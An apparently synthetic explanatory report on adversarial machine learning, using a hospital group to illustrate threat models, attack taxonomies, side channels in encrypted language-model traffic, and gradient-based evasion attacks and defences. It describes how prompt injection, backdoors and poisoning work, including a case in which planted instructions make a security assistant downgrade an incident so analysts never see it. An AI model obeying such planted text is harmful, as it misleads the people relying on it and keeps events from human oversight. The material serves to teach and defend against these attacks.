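# Security threats to machine learning when data is shared: how attacks use the mathematics of learning

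## Learned systems, the routes their data travels, and the attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and the examples often come from people its developers do not know. In an early case from 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learned spam filter could be used to find which words to add to a spam message to get it past another. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first attacks on training data to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam classifiers. They also counted more than 11,000 papers in the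 field on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

### A model and one training step

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training sets those numbers from data. Take a toy diagnostic model that scores a patient from a single blood marker, x:

s = w × x + b

The two parameters are w and b. The developers want s to be near 1 for patients who have the disease and near 0 for everyone else, so they need a number, called the loss, that measures how wrong a score is. A common choice is the squared error, L = (s − y)², where the label y is the correct answer for that patient.

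Suppose that w = 0.2 and b = 0.1, and that the first record belongs to a patient with a marker of 2 who has the disease, so y = 1. The score is 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the loss is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Calculus gives 2(s − y)x = −2 for w and 2(s − y) = −1 for b. Both rates are negative, so raising either parameter a little lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way against its rate. With a step size of 0.05:

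w = 0.2 − 0.05 × (−2) = 0.3

b = 0.1 − 0.05 × (−1) = 0.15

The same patient now scores 0.3 × 2 + 0.15 = 0.75, and the loss has fallen to 0.0625.

Training on real data repeats this step many times, usually on the average loss over a batch of records, and large models have billions of parameters where the toy has two. Language models learn in the same way, from a loss that measures how badly they predict the next piece of text. In *SoK*, an early survey of the field, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain that this training assumes the sample resembles the population. Developers never see the whole population, so they use the average loss on their sample as a stand-in for the loss across the population. They then check accuracy on test records held back from training, but this is a good guide to future patients only if those patients resemble the sample. On this account, most attacks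 involve someone deliberately breaking that resemblance.

The loss also has a rate of change with respect to the input. After the step above, this rate is 2(s − y)w = −0.15, so a slightly lower marker reading would make the score slightly more wrong. The developers have no use for this rate because they cannot choose the patient's marker level, but an attacker who can alter the reading can use it to increase the error.

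### The hospital group's data

Suppose now that a group of five hospitals builds a full-sized model that takes a chest scan and blood results and returns a probability of lung disease. To collect the data, technicians run the scanner, laboratory staff enter the measurements, and a doctor records the diagnosis that becomes the label. Each of them can read the data they handle and can change it, by mistake or on purpose. The patient can also change the data in a small way, since anything in front of the scanner appears in the image. Papernot and colleagues treat this physical stage as part of the system's attack surface, along with the conversion to digital form, the model, and whatever acts on the model's output.

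Five hospitals see few cases of a rare disease, so they buy scans from a broker and gather others from public web pages. The broker can read and alter any record it sells. Strangers may also be able to alter the data that comes from web pages. Vassilev and colleagues point out that publishers of large datasets sometimes supply a list of web addresses instead of the images themselves, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put different content there.

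The group then pools everything in one store. A hospital can change its own share of the pool, while the store's administrators can read and change all of it. The engineers who run the training, and in practice anyone who controls their machines, can read the data and set the parameters. Software authors can also interfere with training, because an attacker who controls a third-party library can tamper with something as small as its random number generator. Data suppliers can do less at this stage. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attackers who cooperate, note that neither the owner nor the provider of data can see or change settings such as the model's size. A provider of models, by contrast, could build a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger) into the architecture itself.

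Few groups train a model from scratch. The hospitals download a pre-trained model, whose publisher has set its parameters by training it on a large general collection of data, and continue the training on their own scans. The publisher could have put anything into those parameters. The hospitals can read every one of them, but they can tell little from millions of numbers about what the function does on inputs that nobody has tried. Vassilev and colleagues write that ordinary software security scanners can manage some of this risk, but that finding behaviour hidden in parameters needs new methods.

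The law may forbid hospitals to pool their records, or they may decide against it out of caution. In federated learning, each hospital, called a client, keeps its own records and sends model updates to a coordinating server, which combines the updates and returns the new model. The server can change the combined model, and it can read each update unless the hospitals encrypt them. Every hospital has the current parameters and can send back any update it chooses.

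The last stage consists of queries and answers. A doctor at an outside clinic submits a scan and receives a label or a probability. She sees only her input and the answer, whereas the operator can read both her patient's scan and the model. If a language model drafts the written report and fetches guidelines or old letters to do so, the people who wrote those documents can also change its input, without sending a query.

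### Goal, knowledge and capability

With so many people along the data's route, no one can judge whether the model is secure without first specifying the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

Attackers' goals follow the usual division in computer security into integrity, availability and confidentiality. An attack on integrity makes the system produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker, such as a clean result for a diseased lung. An attack on availability stops other people from getting useful answers in time. Confidentiality here covers the patients' records and, if the hospitals want to keep it secret, the model. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" for both. Papernot and colleagues add that availability belongs to the system around the model, so it makes little sense for a model in isolation, and that attackers often use the same methods against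 availability as against integrity.

Attackers vary in how much they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access knows its parameters, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Definitions of these terms vary. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and call anything between that and black-box access "gray-box", while Papernot and colleagues apply "white-box" to an attacker with partial information. White-box access is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to test a system against the worst case. But attackers can also get this access by accident. If the hospitals put a compressed copy of their model in a phone app, a patient with the right skills may recover its parameters from the phone.

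Capability is what the attacker can access or control. For predictive systems, which output a label or a number, Vassilev and colleagues list control of the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use and the source code, and the ability to send queries. The sixth entry, the "label limit", is a restriction on the attacker, who can insert a scan into the training data but cannot choose its diagnosis. Limits like this make a threat model worth studying. An attacker who can rewrite the whole training set can make the model learn any function, so analyses of poisoning cap the share of the data that the attacker controls.

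A complete threat model for the hospitals might describe a data supplier who wants one patient's scan classified as healthy, knows the architecture but not the parameters, and can add 200 labelled scans to the pool.

### Two ways of sorting attacks

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by type of system, stage of the system's life, goal, capability and knowledge. It mainly divides systems into predictive ones and generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. For generative systems, it adds a further goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on output. The index of attacks also lists supply-chain attacks alongside the goals, although a supply chain is a route that an attacker could use to pursue any of them. Some techniques appear under several goals. Indirect prompt injection, which plants instructions in a document that a language model will later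 read, is listed under availability, integrity and privacy. NIST plans to update the taxonomy annually. In June 2025, it gave notice of an error on the first page of the index in Vassilev and colleagues, which matters to readers who use the index codes.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, instead sort attacks by the direction of harm between two assets, data and models. Poisoning is a data-to-model attack. Recovering training records from a model's answers is model-to-data, and copying a model through its answers is model-to-model. They classify removing watermarks and decrypting protected datasets as data-to-data.

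The two schemes differ most in how they treat inputs that fool a trained model. NIST has a separate section on evasion, such as the altered scan that the model gets wrong. Wang and Luan leave evasion out because they consider it well surveyed already. They do cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safety rules. They file jailbreaks under data to model, even though a jailbreak changes no parameters, and their comparison of the four directions lists jailbreak success under data to data. Their scheme therefore has no clear place for an attack that changes only the output. It also covers more than NIST's in one respect, since breaking a cipher on a dataset need not involve a learned function.

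Another gap is that Wang and Luan's mapping of their attacks onto privacy, integrity and availability marks none as affecting availability, although their text describes poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy. NIST's goals are the safer guide for a hospital listing what it could lose. The directions are more useful for tracing how one attack prepares for another, as when someone copies a model and then uses the copy to recover patients' records.

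For the hospital group, the main classes sort as follows.

| Attack | Hospital case | What the attacker needs | Goal in NIST's scheme | Direction in the data-model scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An altered scan of a diseased lung comes out healthy | Control of an input; often queries | Integrity | Data to data, in passing |
| Poisoning | False records or updates spoil the model's diagnoses | Control of some training data or updates | Availability, integrity | Data to model |
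| Backdoor | A small mark on any scan brings a healthy result | Control of training data and later inputs, or of the model or code | Integrity; for generative systems also privacy | Data to model |
| Membership inference | An insurer learns that a person's record was in the training data | Queries | Privacy | Model to data |
| Data reconstruction | Someone recovers the content of a patient's record | Queries, parameters or updates | Privacy | Model to data |
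| Model extraction | A competitor builds a working copy | Queries | Privacy | Model to model |
| Prompt injection | A line in a referral letter changes the drafted report | Queries, or control of a document the model reads | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse | Data to model, in passing |

### Attack on the learned function, or break-in

An attack on a learned function works through the way training turns data into parameters, or the way the model turns inputs into outputs. Someone who guesses an administrator's password and copies a hospital's patient files uses neither, and could do the same if the hospital had no model. Papernot and colleagues treat the secrecy of data during training as a "traditional access control problem", because it depends on who can reach the machines that hold the data. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave attacks on the underlying platform to existing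 cybersecurity taxonomies.

Such an attack may not require a break-in. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) describes an assistant that summarises security alerts and looks up background material. An attacker plants instructions in that material, and the assistant follows them and gives a serious incident a low rating, so the incident never reaches a human analyst. A test that looks only for compromised machines would pass this system, because the attacker has stolen no credentials and touched no server. The case is an illustration without measurements. To avoid counting every bad output as an attack, the paper requires a feasible path for the attacker, a stated threat model, behaviour that a tester can observe, and a failure of something the system exists to do.

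Using a stolen password to alter training data is both an ordinary break-in and a poisoning attack. Attackers can be expected to combine the two methods. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) includes initial access to a network among the tactics of attacks on machine learning, along with a later stage at which the attacker injects poisoned inputs. If a thief changes the first patient's label in the hospitals' pool from 1 to 0, the training step in the toy model reverses. The parameters fall to w = 0.1 and b = 0.05, and the patient, who is ill, scores 0.25 instead of the 0.75 that the correct label gave. A new password shuts the thief out but leaves the altered parameters in place, so the hospitals still have to find the false labels and train again. If the thief had only deleted the model file, the attack would not have used the mathematics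 of learning, and the hospitals could have restored the model from a backup.

This report tests whether the properties that make learning work also enable the attacks. These properties include dependence on the training data and response to small differences between inputs. If they do enable the attacks, a defence that removes an attack should also make the model somewhat less useful.

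## Data in transit: what encryption hides and what it leaves visible

A record sent to the hospital group's store, or a scan sent from an outside clinic, crosses networks that neither the sender nor the recipient controls. A message has confidentiality if only the intended recipient can read it, integrity if the recipient can detect any change made in transit, and authenticity if the recipient can check who sent it. Integrity here is narrower than in NIST's list of attackers' goals, where it means that the whole system's output is correct.

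Web services usually protect all three properties with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses. The two computers agree on a secret key, and the server presents a certificate in which a trusted organisation vouches for its identity. The client usually proves its identity separately, for instance with a password. The sender's computer encrypts each message with the key and attaches a short check value computed from the key and the message. Someone who changes even one bit in transit cannot produce the matching check value without the key, so the recipient's computer rejects the message.

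Encryption and integrity checks do not show that a message is true. If a clerk enters "healthy" for a patient who is ill, the hospital's computer encrypts the false record and attaches a correct check value. The data store then correctly confirms that the record came from that hospital and that nobody altered it on the way. A referral letter with a planted instruction passes the same checks, as does a harmful model update from a participant in federated learning. TLS stops outsiders from reading or changing those updates in transit, but it does not protect against the sender.

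### What packet sizes give away

Networks carry data in packets. Anyone on the route, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wifi, can see how large each packet is, when it passes and how much two computers exchange in total. Modern ciphers also preserve the length of the text. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as:

size of encrypted text = size of original text + C

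C is a small constant. They stress that TLS was never meant to hide sizes and times, so this is not a flaw in the cryptography. Such a leak, which comes from how a system operates and not from the content it sends, is called a side channel.

Language models make this side channel unusually informative because they produce text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Most services stream the answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes an answer about Portugal in which the packet for the token "Port" had a length of 95 and the packet for "ug" a length of 93. Subtracting the length of each token, four letters and two, leaves an overhead of 91 in both cases, so an eavesdropper who knows the overhead can work out the length of every token.

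Suppose the hospitals' assistant streams a short report with the same overhead, and each word is one token that includes the space before it.

| Token | The | scan | shows | no | mass | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Packet size | 94 | 96 | 97 | 94 | 96 | 92 |

The eavesdropper subtracts 91 from each packet and gets 3, 5, 6, 3, 5, 1. These lengths also fit "The test finds no clot.", so they do not identify the sentence on their own. But if the eavesdropper already expects either "The scan shows no mass." or "The scan shows a mass.", the fourth packet reveals the diagnosis, because it measures 94 for "no" and 93 for "a". Some services resend the whole text so far with each new token. The packets would then measure 94, 99, 105, 108, 113 and 114, and the differences between consecutive packets give the same lengths from the second token onwards.

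### Rebuilding an assistant's answers

An eavesdropper usually has no short list of candidate sentences. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) counted 880 English nouns of four letters and 905 of five, so a sentence missing one of each has almost 800,000 grammatical completions. They narrowed the choice by exploiting the predictable style in which AI assistants write.

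Their method split the sequence of token lengths at each token of length 1, because such tokens are nearly always punctuation, and merged any segment of fewer than ten tokens with the next one. They then trained two copies of T5, an existing language model suited to translation, to turn lengths into text. One copy guessed the first segment of an answer, and the other guessed each later segment, using the guessed text of the previous segment as context. The training data came from a public collection of about 570,000 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4, and they held back 10,000 of these for testing.

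Weiss and colleagues scored each guess from −1 to 1 by how close its meaning was to the original's, and counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

| Result | Opening segment | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.5 (topic inferred) | 54.5% | 38.0% |
| Score above 0.9 | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| Every character correct | 13.8% | 0.3% |

The paper's main figures, 29% of responses reconstructed and 55% with the topic inferred, are for opening segments. The threshold for success is also low. In one case counted as a success, the original sentence said that alcohol could harm liver function, but the reconstruction said sleep patterns instead. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user asked about drinking but would have been wrong about the medical complaint.

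The success rate for opening segments in captured traffic was 38.2% for ChatGPT in a browser and 40.9% for Microsoft's Copilot, although the attack model was trained only on GPT-4's answers. OpenAI's API sent tokens in pairs, which cut the rate to 17.7%. When Weiss and colleagues trained on general web text instead of an assistant's answers, the rate on GPT-4's test answers fell to about 5%. The attack therefore relied mostly on the assistants' stock phrases. Cloudflare reproduced the supplied examples but found that accuracy varied greatly with other prompts and models. It also pointed out that the attacker cannot check a guess, so a fluent reconstruction may be almost entirely wrong.

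### Recognising a topic

A government that wants to know who is asking about a banned subject needs only the topic of a conversation, not the wording of the answer. McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether a passive eavesdropper could pick out one topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. They used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, and put each version to 28 commercial models 100 times. For comparison, they used 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They trained three kinds of classifier to tell the two sets of traffic apart, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for the test.

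A classifier's precision is the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and its recall is the share of conversations on the topic that it flags. The study's main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), combines the two across all thresholds, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. McDonald and Bar Or write that scores exceeded 98% for 17 of the 28 models, but their results show 12 above 98%, one at 98.0%, and 17 in total above 97%. Classifiers scored between 82% and 84% for Google's Gemini models and between 71% and 78% for Amazon's Nova models. For most models, packet sizes alone were nearly as informative as sizes and timing together.

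Conversations about money laundering would be rare on a real network. The study therefore projects its results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for every one on that topic, and reports 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall for 17 models. The test set is too small to establish this. Several models fall to 10.5% precision at 50% recall, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations would produce. At that rate, there would be 4.27 false alarms per 10,000 background conversations and an average of 0.5 correct detections, and 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) is 10.5%. A projected precision of 100% thus seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a sample of roughly this size. If the true false-alarm rate were one in 5,000, a sample of that size would probably contain no false alarms, yet precision at 20% recall would be only 9%.

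McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively. They also expect real attackers to do better in some respects, because an attacker could watch the same user repeatedly and collect more training data. When they gathered 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, accuracy rose as they trained on more of them. But the background questions ranged from rainbows to job screening, so the experiment does not measure how well an eavesdropper could distinguish money laundering from a similar subject such as tax fraud.

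### Countermeasures and their cost

Providers can add random padding to each packet, send tokens in batches, or mix dummy packets into the stream. Cloudflare chose padding after Weiss and colleagues contacted it, and added a field of random length to every streamed message. OpenAI and Microsoft later added similar padding. Cloudflare wrote that the attacker "essentially loses the required input signal". That is a reasonable claim about reading individual token lengths, but measurements by McDonald and Bar Or are evidence against it for inferring topics. The table gives their AUPRC figures for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and the countermeasures helped it little. They tested padding on live traffic and modelled the other two methods on recorded traffic.

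| Countermeasure | Main cost | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | More data for each token | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | Text appears in jumps | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets | Two to three times the traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Random padding still reveals information about an answer, partly because the random amounts average out over many tokens. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 30 characters, chosen at random, to each of 400 tokens. An eavesdropper cannot reliably tell a three-letter token from a ten-letter one. But the padding adds up to about 6,000 characters, with a standard deviation of about 180, so subtracting 6,000 from the total gives a fair estimate of the answer's length. Padding also leaves the number of packets and the time between them visible.

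Batching worked much better for most of the other models in the simulation, where groups of five tokens removed most of the risk. It looks less effective in services that already use it. The attack still scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent about 4.4 tokens at a time. Sending the complete answer at once would hide token lengths, as Weiss and colleagues note, but users would have to wait for it, and an observer could still see its total size. Sending packets of uniform size at a fixed rate gives strong protection but uses more bandwidth and slows the response.

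McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or did not answer. McDonald and Bar Or think that, with padding, the attack is probably not a practical risk for now, although better methods could change that.

### Response times in shared services

Timing can also depend on the content. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so predictable passages arrive in quick bursts. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) showed that the resulting variations in packet timing and size let a network eavesdropper learn sensitive information about encrypted prompts and answers. The speed-up depends on some text being easier to predict, so a provider that delayed the predictable tokens to hide the difference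 would lose much of the benefit.

Another customer of the same service may be able to learn what people have typed from timing, without seeing their traffic. Many prompts begin with the same text, so services save the intermediate results for that text in a cache and reuse them. McDonald and Bar Or describe a 2024 attack by Zheng and colleagues that uses the time saved to test what other people have typed. Suppose a hospital uses a standard letter template with the patient's name near the top, and processing the template takes 400 milliseconds, or 40 if the results are in the cache. An attacker with an ordinary account fills in a name and sends the template. If the answer starts 360 milliseconds early, someone else has probably just requested a letter about that patient. The attacker's own prompt then enters the cache, so a repeat test soon afterwards would get a fast answer whether or not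 anyone else had requested the letter. A separate cache for each customer would stop the leak, but the provider would have to process shared text again for every customer.

Encryption doesn't prevent this attack because the attacker is a legitimate user who measures only her own connection. The same problem arises in databases that replace hand-designed parts, such as the index, with learned ones. A database uses an index to find where a record is stored. A learned index uses a model to predict the position from the record's key, then searches nearby to correct the error. If the keys are 10, 20, ..., 100, the rule "position = key / 10" is exact. If another user adds the nine keys from 41 to 49, key 50 moves from position 5 to position 14, and the old rule is off by nine places. Retraining a simple model reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Larger errors take longer to correct, so someone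 who times lookups of her own keys can learn where other people's keys are crowded together.

Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learned-Database Systems Security*, carried out an attack of this kind, in which users of an index learned about the distribution of each other's keys by timing queries over their own. They also recovered traces of past queries from a database, and they crashed an index within seconds by inserting data that made its memory use grow exponentially. They conclude that leakage is inherent when several parties share a learned component. A shared index is fast because its model fits everyone's keys, so one user's response times depend on other users' data. Separate models would remove this dependence but would require more memory and training.

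### Radio signals

On a wired connection, an outsider who adds data to an encrypted message causes the check to fail. Radio has no equivalent barrier, because an antenna receives the sum of everything that reaches it:

received signal = wanted signal + attacker's signal + noise

Some models classify this sum directly, before any decryption. They may identify the type of transmission, locate the transmitter, or recognise a person's movements from reflected waves. An attacker therefore needs no key to transmit a weak signal shaped to change the model's decision. If the wanted transmission carries an encrypted message, the receiver may still decode it and confirm that every bit is intact, even though the classifier has misidentified the type of transmission.

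Engineers compare signal powers in decibels, calculated as 10 × log₁₀ of their ratio. An attacking signal at −20 decibels has a hundredth of the wanted signal's power and, because power grows with the square of amplitude, a tenth of its amplitude. In open space, power falls with the square of distance, so a signal sent from 10 metres away arrives 100 times as strong as one sent with equal power from 100 metres away. An attacker at the nearer distance therefore needs only a ten-thousandth of the other transmitter's power to arrive at −20 decibels. Shaping the signal is harder than making it strong enough, because walls and movement alter it on the way, and it may also have to arrive at the right moment.

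*Network Security Empowered by Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collects research on several such systems. The research includes white-box and black-box attacks on models that recognise human activity from millimetre-wave radar, which a hospital might use to detect falls, and attacks on models that estimate positions from wireless signals. In one study of transmitter location, training the model on both attacked and clean signals was an effective defence. This training changes the function the model learns, whereas encryption would have protected only the message.

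## Small input changes that alter a model's decision

An evasion attack changes the input but not the trained model. Researchers usually write the altered input as x + δ, where x is the original input and δ lists the change to each number in x. The altered input is an adversarial example if the model classifies x correctly but x + δ incorrectly, although the correct class is still the same and no entry of δ is larger in size than a bound, r. In a targeted attack, the wrong class must also be one the attacker chose. On a scan with 256 brightness levels, stored as numbers from 0 to 1, r = 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every pixel by up to eight levels. Some researchers instead limit the overall length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

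Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed early on, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that hardly perceptible changes can make image classifiers fail. They found these changes by maximising the prediction error. This search distinguishes evasion from random noise, which raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of its effect cancels out.

Unfamiliar inputs are a different problem from small input changes, because none of the classes the model knows is correct, so there is no correct decision to alter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 images of pure noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network was badly overconfident, giving some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of the images.

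### The derivative that training and attack share

In the toy diagnostic model, with score s and label y, the loss changes at these rates:

rate for the parameter w = 2(s − y) × x

rate for the input x = 2(s − y) × w

Both contain the factor 2(s − y), the rate at which the loss changes with the score. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for networks with many layers, starts from this factor and works backwards to the parameters of each layer. One more step gives the rates for the input. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on fixed inputs. An attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and uses the rates for the input to find changes to it that raise the loss.

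A single blood marker gives the attacker little to work with. If w = 0.3, lowering the marker by 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.03. An image has thousands of inputs, and their effects add up. For a linear score, s = w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ + b, the change is:

change in s = w₁δ₁ + ... + wₙδₙ

Each term can add at most r × |wᵢ|, where the bars mean size without sign. It reaches this maximum when δᵢ has size r and the same sign as wᵢ. The terms do not affect one another, so the attacker can maximise them all at once:

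largest change in s = r × (|w₁| + ... + |wₙ|)

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.02 and r = 8/255, the largest change is 3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 1.93. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, the total would typically be √3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.035. The deliberate change is about 55 times as large, although every input changes by the same amount in both cases.

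Suppose the model uses the logistic function to convert scores to probabilities, so a score of 1 means a 73% probability of disease. Random changes would typically leave the probability between 72% and 74%, but the worst change would reduce it to 28%. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the worst change on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. With r = 0.25, a large bound that still leaves the digits readable to people, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

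### Following the gradient

A neural network is not linear, but near any one input a linear function often approximates it well. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses this approximation and takes a single step:

x′ = x + r × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

With r = 0.25, the method made one of the digit-recognition networks misclassify 89.4% of test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

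The gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can miss better attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient each time. After each step, it resets any pixel value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For example, suppose the limit is eight levels and each step is two. If a pixel's original value was 100 and it is now 107, a step up would take it to 109, so PGD sets it to 108.

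Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much higher losses, though they allow that rare points with far higher losses may exist. Test results also depend on the number of steps in the attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one of their defended networks classified 56.1% of attacked images correctly under the one-step method and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with the same bound.

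### Attacks without the parameters

An attacker who sees only the model's scores can estimate the gradient by querying the model twice for each input value, once with the value slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered. An image with 3,072 input values therefore takes 6,144 queries per gradient. Random search often needs fewer. The Square Attack alters square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that make the correct class less likely. The hospital group could hinder both methods by returning only a diagnosis, but its doctors would then no longer see the probability.

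The attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data, compute an input that fools it, and send that input to the real model. Szegedy and colleagues found that the same change could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. This transfer can also happen between different types of model. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) cites images designed against a neural network that also fool a decision tree, and others that still work when photographed. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that attackers have used transfer against real-world image classification and object detection systems.

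Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks between models to different models learning similar weights from similar data. They built attacks on a deep network and tried them on a simple linear classifier. When both models made a mistake, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A theorem in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) supports part of this account by showing that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, two accurate classifiers must share some adversarial changes. If they disagree on 1% of inputs, the guaranteed share of inputs with a common adversarial change is two percentage points below the guarantee for one classifier.

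An attack's success depends heavily on the substitute model used to create it. The defended CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Attacks created on a separate copy with the same defence reduced its accuracy to 64.2%. An attacker who didn't know about the defence would have used a copy with ordinary training, which reduced accuracy only to 86.0%.

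### Rival explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to linearity. Engineers choose nearly linear network parts because these are easier to train, but small changes add up in such networks much as they do in the worked example. Moving an image steadily in the attack direction produced wrong answers over a wide range rather than in isolated pockets, which supports this explanation. They tested a network whose units respond only to inputs near stored points. It misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%. However, networks of this type generalise poorly, and deeper versions were hard to train.

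A strict version of this account requires the network to be exactly linear between an image and its altered copy. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by calculating where a network switches from one linear piece to another. The original and altered images lay on different pieces, and the attack direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. This rules out the strict version, but small effects can still add up across many pieces if the pieces have similar slopes.

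In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead that the vulnerability comes from patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a small change to the input can reverse. They call these patterns non-robust features. In a chest scan, one might be a faint texture that accompanies a disease but that no radiologist would notice. A model trained only for accuracy is likely to use this texture because it helps predict the disease.

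Their main experiment altered training images slightly towards another class and labelled them as that class. To a person, the labels looked wrong, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. Yet networks trained on these images classified unaltered images with useful accuracy, so the small changes must have carried real information about the classes. The result held even when each original class always received the same wrong label, which made the visible content of the images consistently misleading. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that the theory does not cover every attack. Some adversarial examples, which the paper calls "adversarial bugs", seem to exploit blind spots in one network's parameters without adding or removing any useful feature.

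A third explanation is superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so some features must share directions. Suppose a network has to report which of four diseases has the most evidence, but has only two internal numbers. It could store the evidence for A minus that for C in the first, and the evidence for B minus that for D in the second. This works well if patients rarely show evidence of two diseases that share a number. For a patient with evidence of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, the numbers are 0.6 and 0.5, and the network correctly answers A. If an attacker adds 0.2 of evidence for C, the first number falls to 0.4 and the network answers B, even though A still has the most evidence.

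Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested networks on an artificial task of this kind. They calculated the best attack from the directions in which each network stored its classes, and compared it with the attack PGD found. The alignment was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Since these networks were linear, a gradient attack should find nearly this direction anyway, so a control experiment provides stronger evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer.

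Superposition could also explain why attacks transfer between models. When the inputs were unrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the inputs in pairs raised the rate to 33%. When a common pattern linked all the inputs, the arrangements became almost identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues used the stored class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the network represented the ten classes in two dimensions, but 0.16 when it used ten. The network with two dimensions was also much less accurate, at 58.7% against 89.3%. Superposition in the final layer therefore explained little about attacks on the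 better classifier. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay, a common training method that favours small weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) think superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, they found that training small artificial networks to resist attacks also reduced their superposition. Tests on a real image network gave similar evidence, but they had to measure superposition indirectly and could not test whether changing it would affect robustness.

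The accounts based on features and superposition may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave an artificial network 100 features and made 70 of them fragile. A network trained against attacks dropped exactly those 70, leaving fewer to pack together. But Elimadi had made the fragile features 30 times weaker than the others, so their loss is unsurprising, and real features may not divide so neatly. The accounts still have different implications. If crowding inside the network is the main cause, a larger network could keep all its features and become robust. But if the fragile patterns are in the data, a larger network can still learn them, and it would have to give up information that helps with ordinary images to resist attacks.

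### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training procedure. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as a problem with two opposed parts:

choose parameters to minimise: the average over records of [the largest loss for any δ within r]

The attacker solves the problem in brackets, and the developer solves the outer minimisation. At each training step, the computer attacks the current model with PGD, then trains it on the altered images with their correct labels. If the attack takes seven steps, each training step requires about eight gradient calculations instead of the one needed in ordinary training.

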